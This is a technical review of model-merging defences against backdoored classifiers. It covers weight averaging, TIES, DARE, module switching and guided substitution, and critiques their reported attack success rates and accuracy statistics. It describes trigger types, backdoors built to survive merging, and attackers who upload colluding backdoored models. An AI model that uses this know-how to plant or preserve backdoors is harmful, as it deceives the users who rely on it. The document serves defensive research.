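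Training length has a similar effect. Arora and colleagues trained clean and backdoored models for three, six or nine epochs (passes through the training data) and merged them in pairs. Merging worked less well when the backdoored model had trained for longer than its partner. In the worst case, where the backdoored model trained for nine epochs and its partner for three, the merged model still had an ASR of 67.3%. Longer training usually moves the weights further and makes the model more confident, so the backdoored model has more influence on the average even though the two are weighted equally.

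In the toy example, a trigger that adds t to a clean margin of −c fails only when the number of merged models, n, is greater than t ÷ c. Doubling t therefore doubles this threshold, from three models to six. An attacker can try to increase t by training the suspect model for more epochs, though this is a crude method. Attackers can also design a backdoor specifically to survive merging.

Arora and colleagues reply that merging many models evens out the differences. They had three versions of the clean model and of each of the five backdoored ones, trained for different lengths, which gives 3⁶ = 729 possible merges. They tested 200 of these, chosen at random. ASR varied somewhat but stayed close to the benign floor, and they conclude that the defence does not depend on training length.

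This is good evidence about accidental differences between models from a public hub, but weaker evidence about an attacker who deliberately trains for longer than everyone else. For any one suspect model, only one of the 729 merges combines nine epochs of training for that model with three for all the others, and that merge had a 27% chance of being sampled. The experiment also stops at nine epochs, but an attacker could train for longer. An evaluator could run this worst-case merge for each trigger, then lengthen the suspect model's training until clean accuracy falls.

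### How many models are enough?

Later experiments confirm that ASR can drop suddenly as the number of models rises. When Li and colleagues averaged two backdoored RoBERTa-large models, BadNet's ASR on film reviews was 56.3%, 63.9% or 74.0%, depending on the other model. With three models, each with a different backdoor, it fell to between 5.9% and 10.8%, against a floor of 4.1%. The toy example behaves the same way just above its threshold.

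The threshold varies between backdoors. When Li and colleagues merged a BadNet model with an inserted-sentence model in RoBERTa-large, the inserted sentence had an ASR of only 7.4%. The same merge in BERT-large left it at 60.1%, so a result on one architecture may not carry over to another. Poisoning less data did not make the backdoors easier to dilute. When Li and colleagues reduced the poisoning rate from 20% to 1%, the inserted sentence's ASR after the RoBERTa-large merge rose from 7.4% to 27.2%, and BadNet's hardly changed.

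Averaging ten models can remove an ordinary backdoor. Pawlak and colleagues averaged one backdoored image classifier with nine clean ones for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. A fixed-pattern BadNet trigger had an ASR of 0.2% in the merged model, and clean accuracy matched that of a merge of only clean models. However, a trigger designed for merging kept an ASR of 27% in the same test and 84% on a second dataset. Merging can even spread such a backdoor. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) reports that merging models for different tasks raised the average ASR from 55.6% to 69.6% on tasks the attacker had not targeted.

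Merging more models helps only if they do not carry the same backdoor. If k of the n models carry it, the toy margin becomes −2 + 6k ÷ n, which depends on the share k/n, not on the number of models. Li and colleagues averaged four models, two with the BadNet backdoor and two with the inserted sentence, and measured ASRs of 56.3% and 7.4%, exactly as in the two-model merge. Their other two pairings also gave identical figures. This suggests that they merged exact copies, which would necessarily produce the same averaged weights as before. Using two separately trained models with the same backdoor would be a more informative test. Either way, an attacker who supplies five of ten models reduces the defence to a merge of two.

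Opposite backdoors do not reliably cancel out. Li and colleagues merged two film-review models with the same rare-word trigger, which was meant to make one model answer "negative" and the other "positive". The merged model labelled 78.0% of triggered positive reviews "negative", but only 2.4% of triggered negative reviews "positive". If the two backdoors had been equally strong, the trigger should have had little effect.

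### Do Fisher merging and TIES work better?

Fisher merging takes a weighted average. It scores each weight in a model by how strongly the model's output depends on it, and a model with a higher score counts more in the average for that weight. The suspect model's share therefore depends on the scores instead of being fixed at 1/n. TIES-Merging first discards the small changes in each update. For each remaining weight, it then picks the direction with more support, up or down, and averages only the changes in that direction.

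In the six-model merges of Arora and colleagues, the choice of merging method made little difference. Average ASR on film reviews was 23.1% for plain averaging, 23.5% for Fisher merging and 22.8% for TIES. Fisher merging was slightly worse than plain averaging on all four datasets, and TIES was slightly better on three. But TIES did worse than plain averaging with the IMDB, Yelp and Amazon partners, so the researchers kept to plain averaging.

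The difference was much larger when Li and colleagues merged only two models. They tried ten pairs on each dataset, some with a clean partner and some with two different backdoors. The mean ASR across the ten merges, in per cent, was:

| Dataset | Plain averaging | TIES |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 35 | 52 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 49 | 64 |
| News topics (AG News) | 48 | 79 |
| Small pictures (CIFAR-10) | 18 | 19 |

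TIES did worse than plain averaging in all 30 merges of text models, probably because of its averaging rule. Suppose the backdoor changes a weight by 0.4 and the partner's change to that weight is so small that TIES discards it. Plain averaging would roughly halve the backdoor's change to 0.2, but TIES would keep the full 0.4 because no other change is left to average. With six models, there is a better chance that another model has made a large change to the same weight. The CIFAR-10 results are less useful for comparing the two methods, because both had reached the floor of about 10% in several of those merges.

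Li and colleagues also tested DARE, which drops a random part of each update and scales up the rest. When they used it to merge two news classifiers, one with the inserted-sentence backdoor and one with the synonym backdoor, the average ASR was 50.4%, compared with 73.1% for TIES. An evaluator who reported only this average would miss that the inserted-sentence backdoor still worked 99.6% of the time, while the synonym backdoor's ASR had fallen to 1.2%. Plain averaging left ASRs of 39.5% for the inserted sentence and 17.8% for synonyms.

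## How does switching layers between models differ from averaging them?

Switching copies each module whole from one source model, so the merged model has some parts of the backdoor at full strength and lacks the others. Averaging keeps every part at reduced strength. In tests with two models, switching usually left a lower attack success rate (ASR) than averaging. But this advantage came mostly from one kind of trigger, and it depended on the switching plan and on a final choice between candidate models. With three models, the two methods did about equally well.

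### Switching, reordering and stacking

Module switching leaves every module in its original position, so layer 5 of the merged model can only come from layer 5 of one of the sources. Reordering the layers within a single model is a different operation, and it destroys an ordinary network's accuracy. *LayerShuffle* (2024) reports that an image classifier's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 82.6% to 0.13% when its layers ran in an arbitrary order. With special training, the same design reached 62.8% in arbitrary order, but its accuracy in the normal order dropped to 75.2%.

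*Robust Ensemble Model Training via Random Layer Sampling Against Adversarial Attack* (2020) is closer to what layer shuffling means here. Its method draws each layer at random from M models of the same structure, which gives M^L possible networks with L layers, or about 16.8 million for two models of 24 layers. However, the method trains an ensemble to resist adversarial examples rather than repairing a backdoored model. "Layer shuffling" does not appear to be an established name for a backdoor defence. The nearest evidence comes from module switching with plans found by search, which may do better than random plans.

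Passthrough merging also copies layers whole, but it stacks blocks of layers from different models end to end. If a defender puts the last 16 layers of one 24-layer classifier on top of the first 16 of another, the result has 32 layers. Layers 9 to 16 appear twice, once from each source, and the second layer 9 receives its input from the first layer 16. Results for module switching may not hold for a model built this way.

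### How MSD finds a switching plan

Li and colleagues presented the module-switching defence (MSD) at ICLR 2026. They hypothesise that a backdoor is a shortcut running through particular modules, and that two separately backdoored models rarely use the same ones. If so, replacing a module on the shortcut with its counterpart from another model should break the shortcut. MSD mixes the two models so thoroughly that a shortcut through neighbouring modules is unlikely to survive intact, without trying to identify which modules the shortcut uses.

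BERT and RoBERTa are Transformers, networks made of stacked, similar layers. MSD divides each layer into six modules. Four are weight matrices in the attention block, which passes information between words. The query (Q) and key (K) matrices determine how strongly each word draws on the others, and the value (V) and output (O) matrices determine what it takes from them. The other two modules, I and P, are the input and output matrices of the feed-forward block, which processes each word separately. RoBERTa-large has 24 layers, so it has 144 modules, and two source models allow 2¹⁴⁴ plans, or about 2 × 10⁴³.

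MSD scores a plan by five rules:

- Within a layer, it subtracts a point for each pair of adjacent modules from the same source, such as Q and K.
- Between consecutive layers, it subtracts a point for each direct connection between modules from the same source, such as P in layer 5 and Q in layer 6.
- Skip connections add a block's input to its output, so a signal can travel past the modules in between. MSD penalises modules from the same source that are linked in this way, but halves the penalty with each layer of distance. Modules one layer apart cost half a point, and modules five layers apart cost 1/32.
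- For balance, it subtracts points when one model supplies more than its share of any module type. With two models and 24 layers, each should supply 12 of the Q matrices.
- For diversity, it adds a point for each distinct pattern of sources within a layer.

The first three penalties are based on guesses about how a backdoor signal travels. The rule on skip connections has some independent support, since *Backdoor Defense via Suppressing Model Shortcuts* (2022) reports a link between backdoors and skip connections.

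MSD uses an evolutionary search because no formula gives the best plan. The search starts with a set of random plans, then repeatedly picks a high-scoring one, changes it at random, scores the new version and discards the worst plans in the set. Li and colleagues ran this for 2 million generations. Because the search uses only the architecture, they could use one plan for RoBERTa-large, BERT-large and DeBERTa-v3-large, which all have 24 layers.

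### Choosing between two candidates

A two-model plan has sources 1 and 2, and the defender can assign the suspect model to either. This gives two candidates, each taking from the suspect model what the other takes from the partner. MSD chooses between them in two steps.

The defender first looks for the attacker's target class. For each source model and for their average, the defender starts from a random input, adjusts it until the model predicts a given class, and records the final layer's features. Li and colleagues expect this procedure to find the trigger's features in a backdoored model, because such a model prioritises them. The defender then compares the recorded features with those of clean examples from other classes and takes the class with the greatest total distance as the suspected target.

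The defender then uses the averaged model's features for that class as a stand-in for the backdoor. The defender runs clean examples from the other classes through both candidates and keeps the one whose features are further from the stand-in on average. The default is 50 clean examples per class, which is about what the film-review company's hundred reviews provide. The selection takes less than a minute.

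### The two-layer theorem

Li and colleagues support switching with a theorem about a simplified network that has two layers and no activation function, so its output for an input x is W₂W₁x. Take two models, i and j, fine-tuned from the same weights, and define

a = W₂(ΔW₁ʲ − ΔW₁ⁱ)x

b = (ΔW₂ʲ − ΔW₂ⁱ)W₁x

Here a is the change in model i's output when its first layer is replaced with model j's, and b is the change when its second layer is replaced instead. The theorem leaves out products of two updates, such as ΔW₂ΔW₁, so model j's output differs from model i's by a + b. The averaged model's output is halfway between them, at a distance of ½‖a + b‖ from each, so the two distances add up to ‖a + b‖.

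A switched model with its first layer from i and its second from j differs from model i by b and from model j by a. Its distances add up to ‖a‖ + ‖b‖. The opposite switched model has the same two distances in reverse, so its total is the same. The theorem states that the total for averaging is never greater than the mean total for switching:

‖a + b‖ ≤ ‖a‖ + ‖b‖

This is the triangle inequality. For example, if a = (3, 0), b = (0, 4) and model i's output is at (0, 0), then model j's output is at (3, 4) and the switched models' outputs are at (0, 4) and (3, 0). These four points are the corners of a rectangle. The average is at the centre, 2.5 from each source, so its distances total 5. Each switched model is 3 from one source and 4 from the other, so its distances total 7. If a and b pointed in the same direction, the two totals would be equal.

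Li and colleagues call this total the backdoor divergence and treat a larger value as stronger suppression of the backdoor. But a larger divergence doesn't necessarily mean a lower attack success rate (ASR), because a switched model can move away from both sources without moving towards the correct answer. The total also counts distance from the partner, which is undesirable if the partner is clean. In the example, both switched models are further than the averaged model from both the backdoored model and the clean one.

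The inequality also holds for every input, including ordinary reviews that both models get right. If the two models give identical outputs for such a review, then a + b = 0 and the averaged model gives that output too. The switched models' outputs differ from it in opposite directions, each by a distance of ‖a‖. The theorem therefore cannot show that switching harms the backdoor more than it harms the ordinary task.

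Real networks have activation functions and many more than two layers. Li and colleagues also simulated 1,000 pairs of two-layer networks, with and without activation functions, and switched models were again further from the backdoor than averaged ones. The simulated backdoors were random changes to the weights, and the distances were between outputs, so these simulations don't measure attack success rate either.

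The averaged model lies at the centre of the rectangle, midway between the two switched models, so its output is the mean of theirs. In the toy example of dilution, averaging two models left a margin of +1, so the attack succeeded. If one switched model has a margin of −1 on the same review, the other must have +3. The first is then safer than the averaged model and the second is less safe, so choosing between them at random would not improve the defender's average margin.

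Switching can still do better than averaging if the parts of a backdoor depend on each other, as the shortcut hypothesis assumes, because removing half of them would then destroy more than half of the backdoor's effect. It can also do better if the defender can tell which switched model is safer. The theorem doesn't establish either condition. Li and colleagues use it to motivate the selection step, because at least one switched model must match or exceed the averaged model's divergence. But in the theorem both always do, and by the same amount, so it gives no basis for choosing between them.

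### How much switching gained over averaging

Li and colleagues merged RoBERTa-large film-review models in pairs. The table gives the ASR in per cent, averaged over the triggers where both models had a backdoor.

| Models merged | Weight averaging | MSD |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet + inserted sentence | 31.9 | 22.0 |
| BadNet + synonyms | 62.2 | 40.4 |
| BadNet + sentence structure | 46.4 | 34.1 |
| Inserted sentence + synonyms | 29.2 | 25.8 |
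| Inserted sentence + sentence structure | 20.5 | 19.4 |
| Synonyms + sentence structure | 51.1 | 52.9 |
| Clean + BadNet | 39.3 | 12.2 |
| Clean + inserted sentence | 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Clean + synonyms | 43.3 | 39.0 |
| Clean + sentence structure | 24.9 | 25.5 |

MSD had the lower ASR in eight of the ten merges, and its clean accuracy stayed within half a point of averaging. Its best result was for BadNet with a clean partner, where ASR fell to 12.2%, 8 points above the floor of 4.1%. Across the four merges that include BadNet, the mean ASR was 45% for averaging and 27% for MSD. Across the other six, the means were 29% and 28%. With only 444 sentences in the triggered test set, an ASR in this range has a sampling error of about two points, so the small differences in the table mean little.

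The pattern is similar on two other text datasets. Using MSD instead of averaging lowered the mean ASR over ten merges from 49% to 45% on the sentence pairs of MNLI and from 48% to 39% on AG News. Across all three datasets, MSD did better than averaging in all 21 merges that involved BadNet or an inserted sentence, both of which add fixed words to the text. It did worse in six of the nine merges that involved only synonyms or sentence structure.

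The sentence-structure trigger had a higher ASR after switching (MSD) than after averaging in 10 of 12 merges, with a mean of 45% compared with 42%. The largest gap was on AG News with a clean partner, where the ASR was 48.0% after MSD and 36.4% after averaging, against a floor of 1.1%. That test used 5,700 triggered articles, so sampling error cannot explain the gap. Perhaps a model needs more of its modules to recognise a sentence structure than a rare word, which would leave no short path for switching to break. Testing MSD only against inserted words would overestimate how well it works.

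The advantage also depends on the poisoning rate. Li and colleagues repeated the three merges of BadNet with another backdoor at lower rates, with these mean ASRs in per cent:

| Poisoning rate | Weight averaging | MSD |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46.9 | 32.2 |
| 10% | 50.1 | 42.2 |
| 1% | 45.4 | 46.4 |

At a 1% poisoning rate, MSD was 2 to 3 points better than averaging on two of the pairs but worse on BadNet with an inserted sentence, at 50.9% compared with 42.8% for averaging. These results don't support the paper's claim that MSD is consistently better across poisoning rates. The attacker chooses the rate, so the company can't count on the 15-point advantage MSD had at 20%.

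Adding a third model lowered ASR far more than switching did. For pairs of backdoored models, Li and colleagues found a mean ASR of 40.2% with averaging and 32.4% with MSD. When they merged three film-review models with different backdoors, the means across four combinations were 14.3% and 13.8%. If the company can find another partner without the suspect model's backdoor, it gains more by adding that partner to a plain average than by switching two models, so MSD is mainly useful to a defender who has only one partner.

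### How much depends on the choice of candidate

Li and colleagues also report the candidates that MSD rejected, which makes it possible to separate the effect of switching from the effect of choosing. The ASRs for the six pairs of backdoored film-review models, in per cent, were:

| Models merged | Chosen candidate | Rejected candidate | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet + inserted sentence | 22.0 | 31.2 | 31.9 |
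| BadNet + synonyms | 40.4 | 72.4 | 62.2 |
| BadNet + sentence structure | 34.1 | 48.5 | 46.5 |
| Inserted sentence + synonyms | 25.8 | 30.3 | 29.2 |
| Inserted sentence + sentence structure | 19.4 | 19.2 | 20.5 |
| Synonyms + sentence structure | 52.9 | 49.6 | 51.1 |
| Average | 32.4 | 41.9 | 40.2 |

In four of the six pairs, averaging falls between the two candidates, as the rectangle would suggest. Choosing between the candidates at random would give an expected ASR of 37.2%, 3 points lower than averaging. Choosing with clean examples lowers it by another 5 points. More than half of MSD's advantage over averaging in these tests therefore comes from the selection step, which is unrelated to breaking shortcuts.

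The selection step chose the safer candidate in four pairs, and one of its two mistakes made almost no difference. But a mistake can be serious. For BadNet with synonyms, the rejected candidate had an ASR 10 points higher than plain averaging, and the company could not have noticed this because the two candidates' clean accuracies were 95.9% and 96.0%.

Using 20 clean examples per class instead of 50 did not make the selection worse overall. Across three pairs and three architectures, the mean ASR was 40.3% with either number, compared with 50.3% for averaging. Individual results did change with 20 examples. For RoBERTa-large, the ASR rose from 22.0% to 27.1% on BadNet with an inserted sentence and fell from 34.1% to 30.3% on BadNet with sentence structure.

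### How much depends on the plan

In one test, almost the whole benefit of switching depended on how long the search ran. Li and colleagues merged the BadNet model with a clean one using two plans, one from the full search and one from a search that stopped after 100,000 iterations without improvement. The full search's plan left an ASR of 12.2%, while the plan from the shorter search left 39.4%, about the same as averaging (39.3%).

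The full search's plan scored −75.0 and the early one −94.2, where higher is better. The main improvement was in the penalty for skip connections, which fell from 48.2 to 24.0, and Li and colleagues credit this for the lower ASR. The higher-scoring plan was worse at separating modules within a layer and had fewer distinct layer patterns. This comparison covers only two plans on one pair of models, so it can't show which difference lowered the ASR.

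They also repeated the search, dropping the first three rules one at a time, and tested the new plans on three pairs. Dropping the rule on consecutive layers increased ASR by 10 to 25 points on all three pairs, and dropping the rule on skip connections increased it by 3 to 17 points. Dropping the rule on modules within a layer increased ASR on two pairs but reduced it from 34.1% to 23.4% on the third, BadNet with sentence structure.

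Each of these tests uses a newly searched plan, so part of any change may be due to chance. Two plans searched with other random seeds and all five rules left ASRs of 23.5% and 30.0% on BadNet with an inserted sentence, compared with 22.0% for the original plan and 31.9% for averaging. The seed alone can therefore change the ASR by 8 points, as much as dropping a rule did in several of the tests. The two extra plans scored −76.5 and −72.0. If the paper lists scores and ASRs in the same order, the plan with the best score of the three had the highest ASR.

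Li and colleagues found that the three plans agree at only 10 of the 144 positions, and they conclude that MSD doesn't rely on a few critical modules. Three plans made by tossing a coin for every module would agree at about 36 positions, so 10 is fewer than expected by chance. The figure is also hard to interpret because two plans that differ at every position produce the same two candidates, with only the labels of the two models exchanged. A fair count of overlap would first match up the labels.

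A company using MSD cannot measure the ASR of its own merged model, so it must rely on the plan's score. The evidence for relying on it is that one low-scoring plan clearly failed, while high-scoring plans had mixed results. Testing many random plans on the same models would show how often a searched plan beats a random one, and would also directly test layer shuffling.

### Switching when several models share a backdoor

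Li and colleagues expect switching to work better than averaging when attackers collude by putting the same backdoor in several models. They merged four film-review models, two with the BadNet backdoor and two with another. Switching (MSD) gave a lower mean attack success rate than averaging in all three tests: 20.5% against 31.9% when the other backdoor was an inserted sentence, 55.7% against 62.2% when it used synonyms, and 33.3% against 46.4% when it used sentence structure.

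The averaging figures are the same as in the two-model merges, probably because the test used two exact copies each of models A and B, which have the same average as A and B alone. If so, we can also learn little about switching from the test. Because the copies are interchangeable, a four-source plan would produce another two-model switch of A and B, but one that wasn't optimised for two models. The search treats the copies as different sources, so it doesn't penalise placing modules from two copies of the BadNet model next to each other. MSD's four-model results were close to its two-model results on two of the pairs. On BadNet with synonyms, ASR was 55.7% with four models and 40.4% with two, and the synonym backdoor alone reached 60.3%, compared with 50.3% under averaging.

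Li and colleagues also tested MSD on the two models with the same rare-word trigger but opposite target labels. The mean ASR was 27.4%, compared with 40.2% for averaging. This case is easier than one where both models answer "negative", because the two backdoors work against each other. If two separately trained models with the same trigger and target happened to put the shortcut in the same modules, replacing a module with its counterpart would remove part of the shortcut and put the same part back.

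### Using suspicious data to choose the modules

MSD has to spread its changes over the whole network because the defender doesn't know where the backdoor is. *Cut the Deadwood Out* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes guided module substitution (GMS), a defence for a developer who trained a model on untrusted data and still has at least a small part of that data. GMS uses the data to decide which modules of the suspect model to replace with those of a single partner model. The film-review company downloaded a finished model, so it could not use GMS in this form.

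The developer draws two small datasets from the training data. The clean set is a random sample, although it contains some poisoned examples. The poisoned set consists of the examples on which the model is most confident, because backdoored models tend to be unusually confident about triggered inputs. GMS uses both sets to estimate how much each possible substitution would weaken the backdoor and how much it would lower accuracy. A weight, 0.4 by default, sets how much the loss of accuracy counts.

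GMS starts by replacing every module, which gives the partner model. At each step it evaluates restoring one type of module, such as all the replaced Q matrices, or one whole layer, and makes the change that gives the best score. It stops when further changes no longer help and returns the best model it found. This greedy search takes much less computation than trying every plan, but it only covers plans that replace the same types of module in each selected layer.

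Tong and colleagues tested GMS on RoBERTa-large film-review models with a clean partner trained on IMDB. The ASRs, in per cent, were:

| Trigger | No defence | Weight averaging | GMS | Benign floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words (BadNet) | 100.0 | 84.4 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| An inserted sentence | 100.0 | 60.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Substituted synonyms | 98.0 | 58.8 | 9.7 | 12.8 |
| A fixed sentence structure | 96.5 | 56.2 | 10.4 | 16.5 |

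GMS reached or came close to the floor for every trigger, including the two that MSD handled worst. But a low ASR is easy to get with a clean partner, because the partner has no backdoor and GMS starts from it. The IMDB partner alone had ASRs between 4.3% and 13.7%. GMS improved on the partner's accuracy, scoring about 92% on film reviews, compared with 89% for the partner and 96% for the backdoored models. The gain was much larger on AG News, where the partner scored only 70%, while the GMS models scored 90% to 93% and kept ASR between 2.4% and 6.5%.

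GMS still removed the backdoor when 70% of the supposedly clean set used to guide the substitution carried the trigger. At 80%, it failed on AG News, where ASR returned to 99.8%, but it still worked on film reviews.

GMS can still work when the partner model has a backdoor, provided it is a different one. Tong and colleagues used GMS on a BadNet model with each of three backdoored partners. The ASR was 4.5% when the partner had a sentence-structure backdoor and 6.9% when it had a BadNet backdoor with different trigger words. When the partner had the same trigger words, the ASR stayed at 100% and clean accuracy was 95.8%. They consider identical backdoors rare in practice. That assumption is reasonable for models from unrelated sources, but not if the attacker also uploaded the partner.

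## What counts as keeping clean utility?

A merged model keeps its clean utility if the drop from a baseline the defender named is smaller than a limit the defender set before testing. Li and colleagues report clean accuracy without setting such a limit. In their tests, module switching lost almost no accuracy on text, but on images it lost up to 4 points compared with plain averaging. Similar clean accuracy is not evidence that a model is safe, because a competent attacker will preserve it.

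### Three comparisons

Papers use clean accuracy to answer three different questions:

- Would anyone download the backdoored model? This compares it with a clean model for the same task.
- Can the defender afford to merge? This compares the merged model with its sources.
- Does accuracy reveal which merged model still has a backdoor? This compares merged models with one another.

*Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two utility goals for an attacker. The uploaded model should match a clean one on its advertised task, so that the user notices nothing before merging. The merged model should match a merge of only clean models on every task. A user has no such clean merge to compare with, so they would check the merged model against its sources or their own needs.

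These aims limit what an attacker can do. Changing the weights a lot may help a backdoor survive, but it can also ruin the ordinary task. Yuan and colleagues tested an existing attack, LoBAM, on the language model Llama-3-8B. At the stronger of two settings, the backdoor survived merging, but the uploaded model scored 0% on its own task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Anyone who tested the model before merging would have rejected it.

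However, an attacker who meets both aims produces a model that matches a clean one on every accuracy test. A test result is evidence of safety only if safe models are more likely to produce it than backdoored ones, so good accuracy rules out attacks that damage accuracy but doesn't rule out a carefully planted backdoor.

Accuracy is no better at telling merged models apart. Li and colleagues used four methods to merge a clean news classifier with one that had an inserted-sentence backdoor (figures in per cent):

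| Merging method | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 95.4 | 56.6 |
| TIES | 95.3 | 93.2 |
| DARE | 95.6 | 3.1 |
| Module switching (MSD) | 95.3 | 16.6 |

TIES and MSD had the same accuracy, but the backdoor worked more than five times as often after TIES. DARE was the most accurate and the safest here. DARE was also the most accurate, at 95.4%, in the merge with a synonym backdoor, but the inserted sentence still triggered its backdoor almost every time.

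Some claims about utility include no baseline. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) sums up the utility of its merging-based defence as "over 90%" accuracy on clean data. A score of 90% would mean two and a half times as many errors for a film-review classifier that started at 96%, but it might be an improvement on a harder task.

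### How precise is an accuracy figure?

If a model has true accuracy p and an evaluator tests it on n independent examples, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

This is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and what the model would score on an unlimited supply of similar examples. Li and colleagues' film-review test set has 872 clean reviews, so at 96% accuracy one standard error is 0.66 points. The attack success rate (ASR) has a larger error because the triggered test set is smaller and the rates are closer to 50%. At an ASR of 30% on 444 triggered reviews, one standard error is 2.2 points. Their other test sets vary a lot in precision:

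| Dataset | Clean examples | Standard error of clean accuracy (points) | Triggered examples | Standard error at 30% ASR (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 872 | 0.66 | 444 | 2.2 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 400 | 1.5 | 285 | 2.7 |
| News topics (AG News) | 7,600 | 0.25 | 5,700 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 0.11 | 9,000 | 0.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 10,000 | 0.35 | 9,950 | 0.5 |

On MNLI, the backdoored models scored 89.5% on average, oddly higher than the clean model's 87.6%. With 400 examples, sampling error may explain a gap of that size.

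The film-review figures matter more, because they come from Li and colleagues' test of an attacker who knew the switching plan. The model adapted to the plan scored 95.6% on clean reviews and the ordinary BadNet model scored 96.0%, a gap of three or four reviews. An unpaired test, which treats the two scores as independent, gives the gap a standard error of about 0.96 points. The gap would have to reach about 1.9 points, or 16 reviews, to be significant at the usual 5% level. So the adaptation may not have reduced accuracy at all, or may have reduced it by 2 points.

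### Paired tests and a margin fixed in advance

Both models judged the same 872 reviews, so the evaluator can do better than an unpaired test. The models get the same result on most reviews, and the gap in accuracy depends only on those that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) build a test on these disagreements in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. Let b be the number of reviews that only the original model gets right, and c the number that only the changed model gets right. If the models are equally accurate, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one, so the p-value is the chance of getting at least b heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin.

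Suppose the ordinary BadNet model gets 10 reviews right that the adapted model gets wrong (b = 10), and the adapted model gets 7 right that the ordinary one gets wrong (c = 7). (These numbers are invented, since Li and colleagues' tables give only overall accuracy.) The standard error of the gap is √(b + c) ÷ n, or 0.47 points, half that of the unpaired test. The p-value is 0.31, so the gap is still not significant. No split would make a four-review gap significant for a single pair of models. Even the most favourable split, 4 to 0, has a p-value of one in sixteen, the chance of a fair coin landing heads four times in a row, which is above 5%.

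Finding no significant difference doesn't show that utility is preserved. A company that tests only ten reviews will almost never detect a loss of 10 points, because the coin-toss test needs at least five reviews that only the original model gets right. In a non-inferiority test, the evaluator chooses a margin m, the smallest loss that would matter, and concludes that utility is preserved only if the data rule out a loss as large as m. In the invented example, the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval for the loss is about 1.1 points, so the adapted model would pass with a margin of 2 points but fail with a margin of 1.

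An evaluator who picks the margin after seeing the result can decide whether the defence counts as keeping clean utility. The margin is also easier to judge as an increase in errors. If a classifier gets 4% of reviews wrong, losing 1 percentage point of accuracy means 25% more errors, and losing 2 points means 50% more.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of test examples this takes. With a 5% error rate, an 80% chance of success and no true loss,

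n = 6.18 × d ÷ m²

where d is the share of examples on which exactly one of the two models is right. If d is 2%, a margin of 2 points takes about 310 reviews and a margin of 1 point takes about 1,240. The 872 film reviews could support a margin of about 1.2 points, and the company's own hundred reviews only about 3.5 points. A true loss below the margin increases the number needed. Singh uses the formula for two-sided equivalence tests, which would succeed only about 60% of the time at these sizes, but it is correct for the one-sided question here.

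Published claims rarely meet this standard in the related field of model compression, where developers shrink a model and report that it performs as well as before. Singh audited 16 such claims from papers, model pages and vendors' documentation, and none used a numerical margin set in advance.

### What three seeds add

Li and colleagues averaged their results over three random seeds. This reduces the effect of chance in training, but it isn't equivalent to using three times as many test reviews, because every run uses the same ones. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) draws a similar distinction between data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from randomness in a model's answers.

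Averaging the three models' scores reduces the standard error more when the models fail on different reviews. The error stays at 0.66 points if they all fail on the same reviews and falls to 0.38 if their errors are unrelated. It is probably closer to 0.66, because some reviews are ambiguous and most models get them wrong. Differences in overall quality between runs would add to the error, but Li and colleagues report only the mean scores, so readers cannot see how large those differences were.

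The mean can also be the wrong number for a security claim, because an attacker can train three models, test them all, and upload the one with the best combination of accuracy and backdoor success.

### What switching cost on images

On all three text datasets, MSD's clean accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of plain averaging. Li and colleagues' image results vary more. Each merged model in the image tests had two backdoors. One was triggered by an added pattern (BadNet), and the other by warping the image (WaNet), transforming it (BATT) or including a physical object (PhysicalBA). All figures are in per cent, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the mean over the two backdoors.

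| Model and dataset | Second backdoor | Accuracy: sources | Accuracy: averaging | Accuracy: MSD | ASR: averaging | ASR: MSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, TinyImageNet | WaNet | 85.8 | 88.2 | 84.2 | 8.6 | 0.4 |
| ViT, TinyImageNet | BATT | 85.8 | 87.3 | 86.8 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| ViT, TinyImageNet | PhysicalBA | 85.8 | 88.5 | 84.8 | 47.2 | 38.7 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | BATT | 95.9 | 96.3 | 94.5 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
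| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 95.8 | 96.1 | 94.4 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | BATT | 95.1 | 96.6 | 95.6 | 12.0 | 11.1 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 95.0 | 96.5 | 96.1 | 10.2 | 9.9 |

(For TinyImageNet, the source figure is the mean of all four backdoored models.)

In every row, averaging was more accurate than both the sources and MSD. Whether MSD appears to keep clean utility therefore depends on the baseline. On ResNet-50, MSD is more accurate than its sources but up to 1 point less accurate than averaging. In the first row, MSD is 1.6 points below the mean accuracy of its sources, 4.0 below averaging and 4.9 below a clean model, which scored 89.1%. The gap to averaging should matter most to a defender who could average the same models instead.

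The 4-point gap is far too large to be sampling error on 10,000 pictures. It means about a third more errors, in exchange for cutting ASR from 8.6% to 0.4%, and some defenders would accept that. The trade-off is harder to justify on ResNet-18, where MSD made about 50% more errors than averaging. ASR hardly changed there because averaging had already brought it close to the roughly 10% measured on clean models for CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues describe MSD's clean accuracy on these networks as similar to averaging's.

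Average accuracy also doesn't show which classes lose accuracy. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, with about 50 test pictures each. A loss of 4 points could mean two more errors in every class, or that the model has stopped recognising eight classes altogether. In the second case, the model has not kept its utility for a user who needs one of those eight classes.

### Why the utility identity gives no guarantee

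Li and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect switching to preserve utility. It concerns the same simplified two-layer network as their theorem on backdoor divergence. They define a model's utility loss L as its output minus the output of the pretrained network. Write u for the part of this difference that comes from the first layer's update, and v for the part that comes from the second layer's. Source model i then has a loss of uᵢ + vᵢ, and source model j has uⱼ + vⱼ. The two switched models have uᵢ + vⱼ and uⱼ + vᵢ. Both pairs contain the same four terms, so

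L(first switched model) + L(second switched model) = L(i) + L(j)

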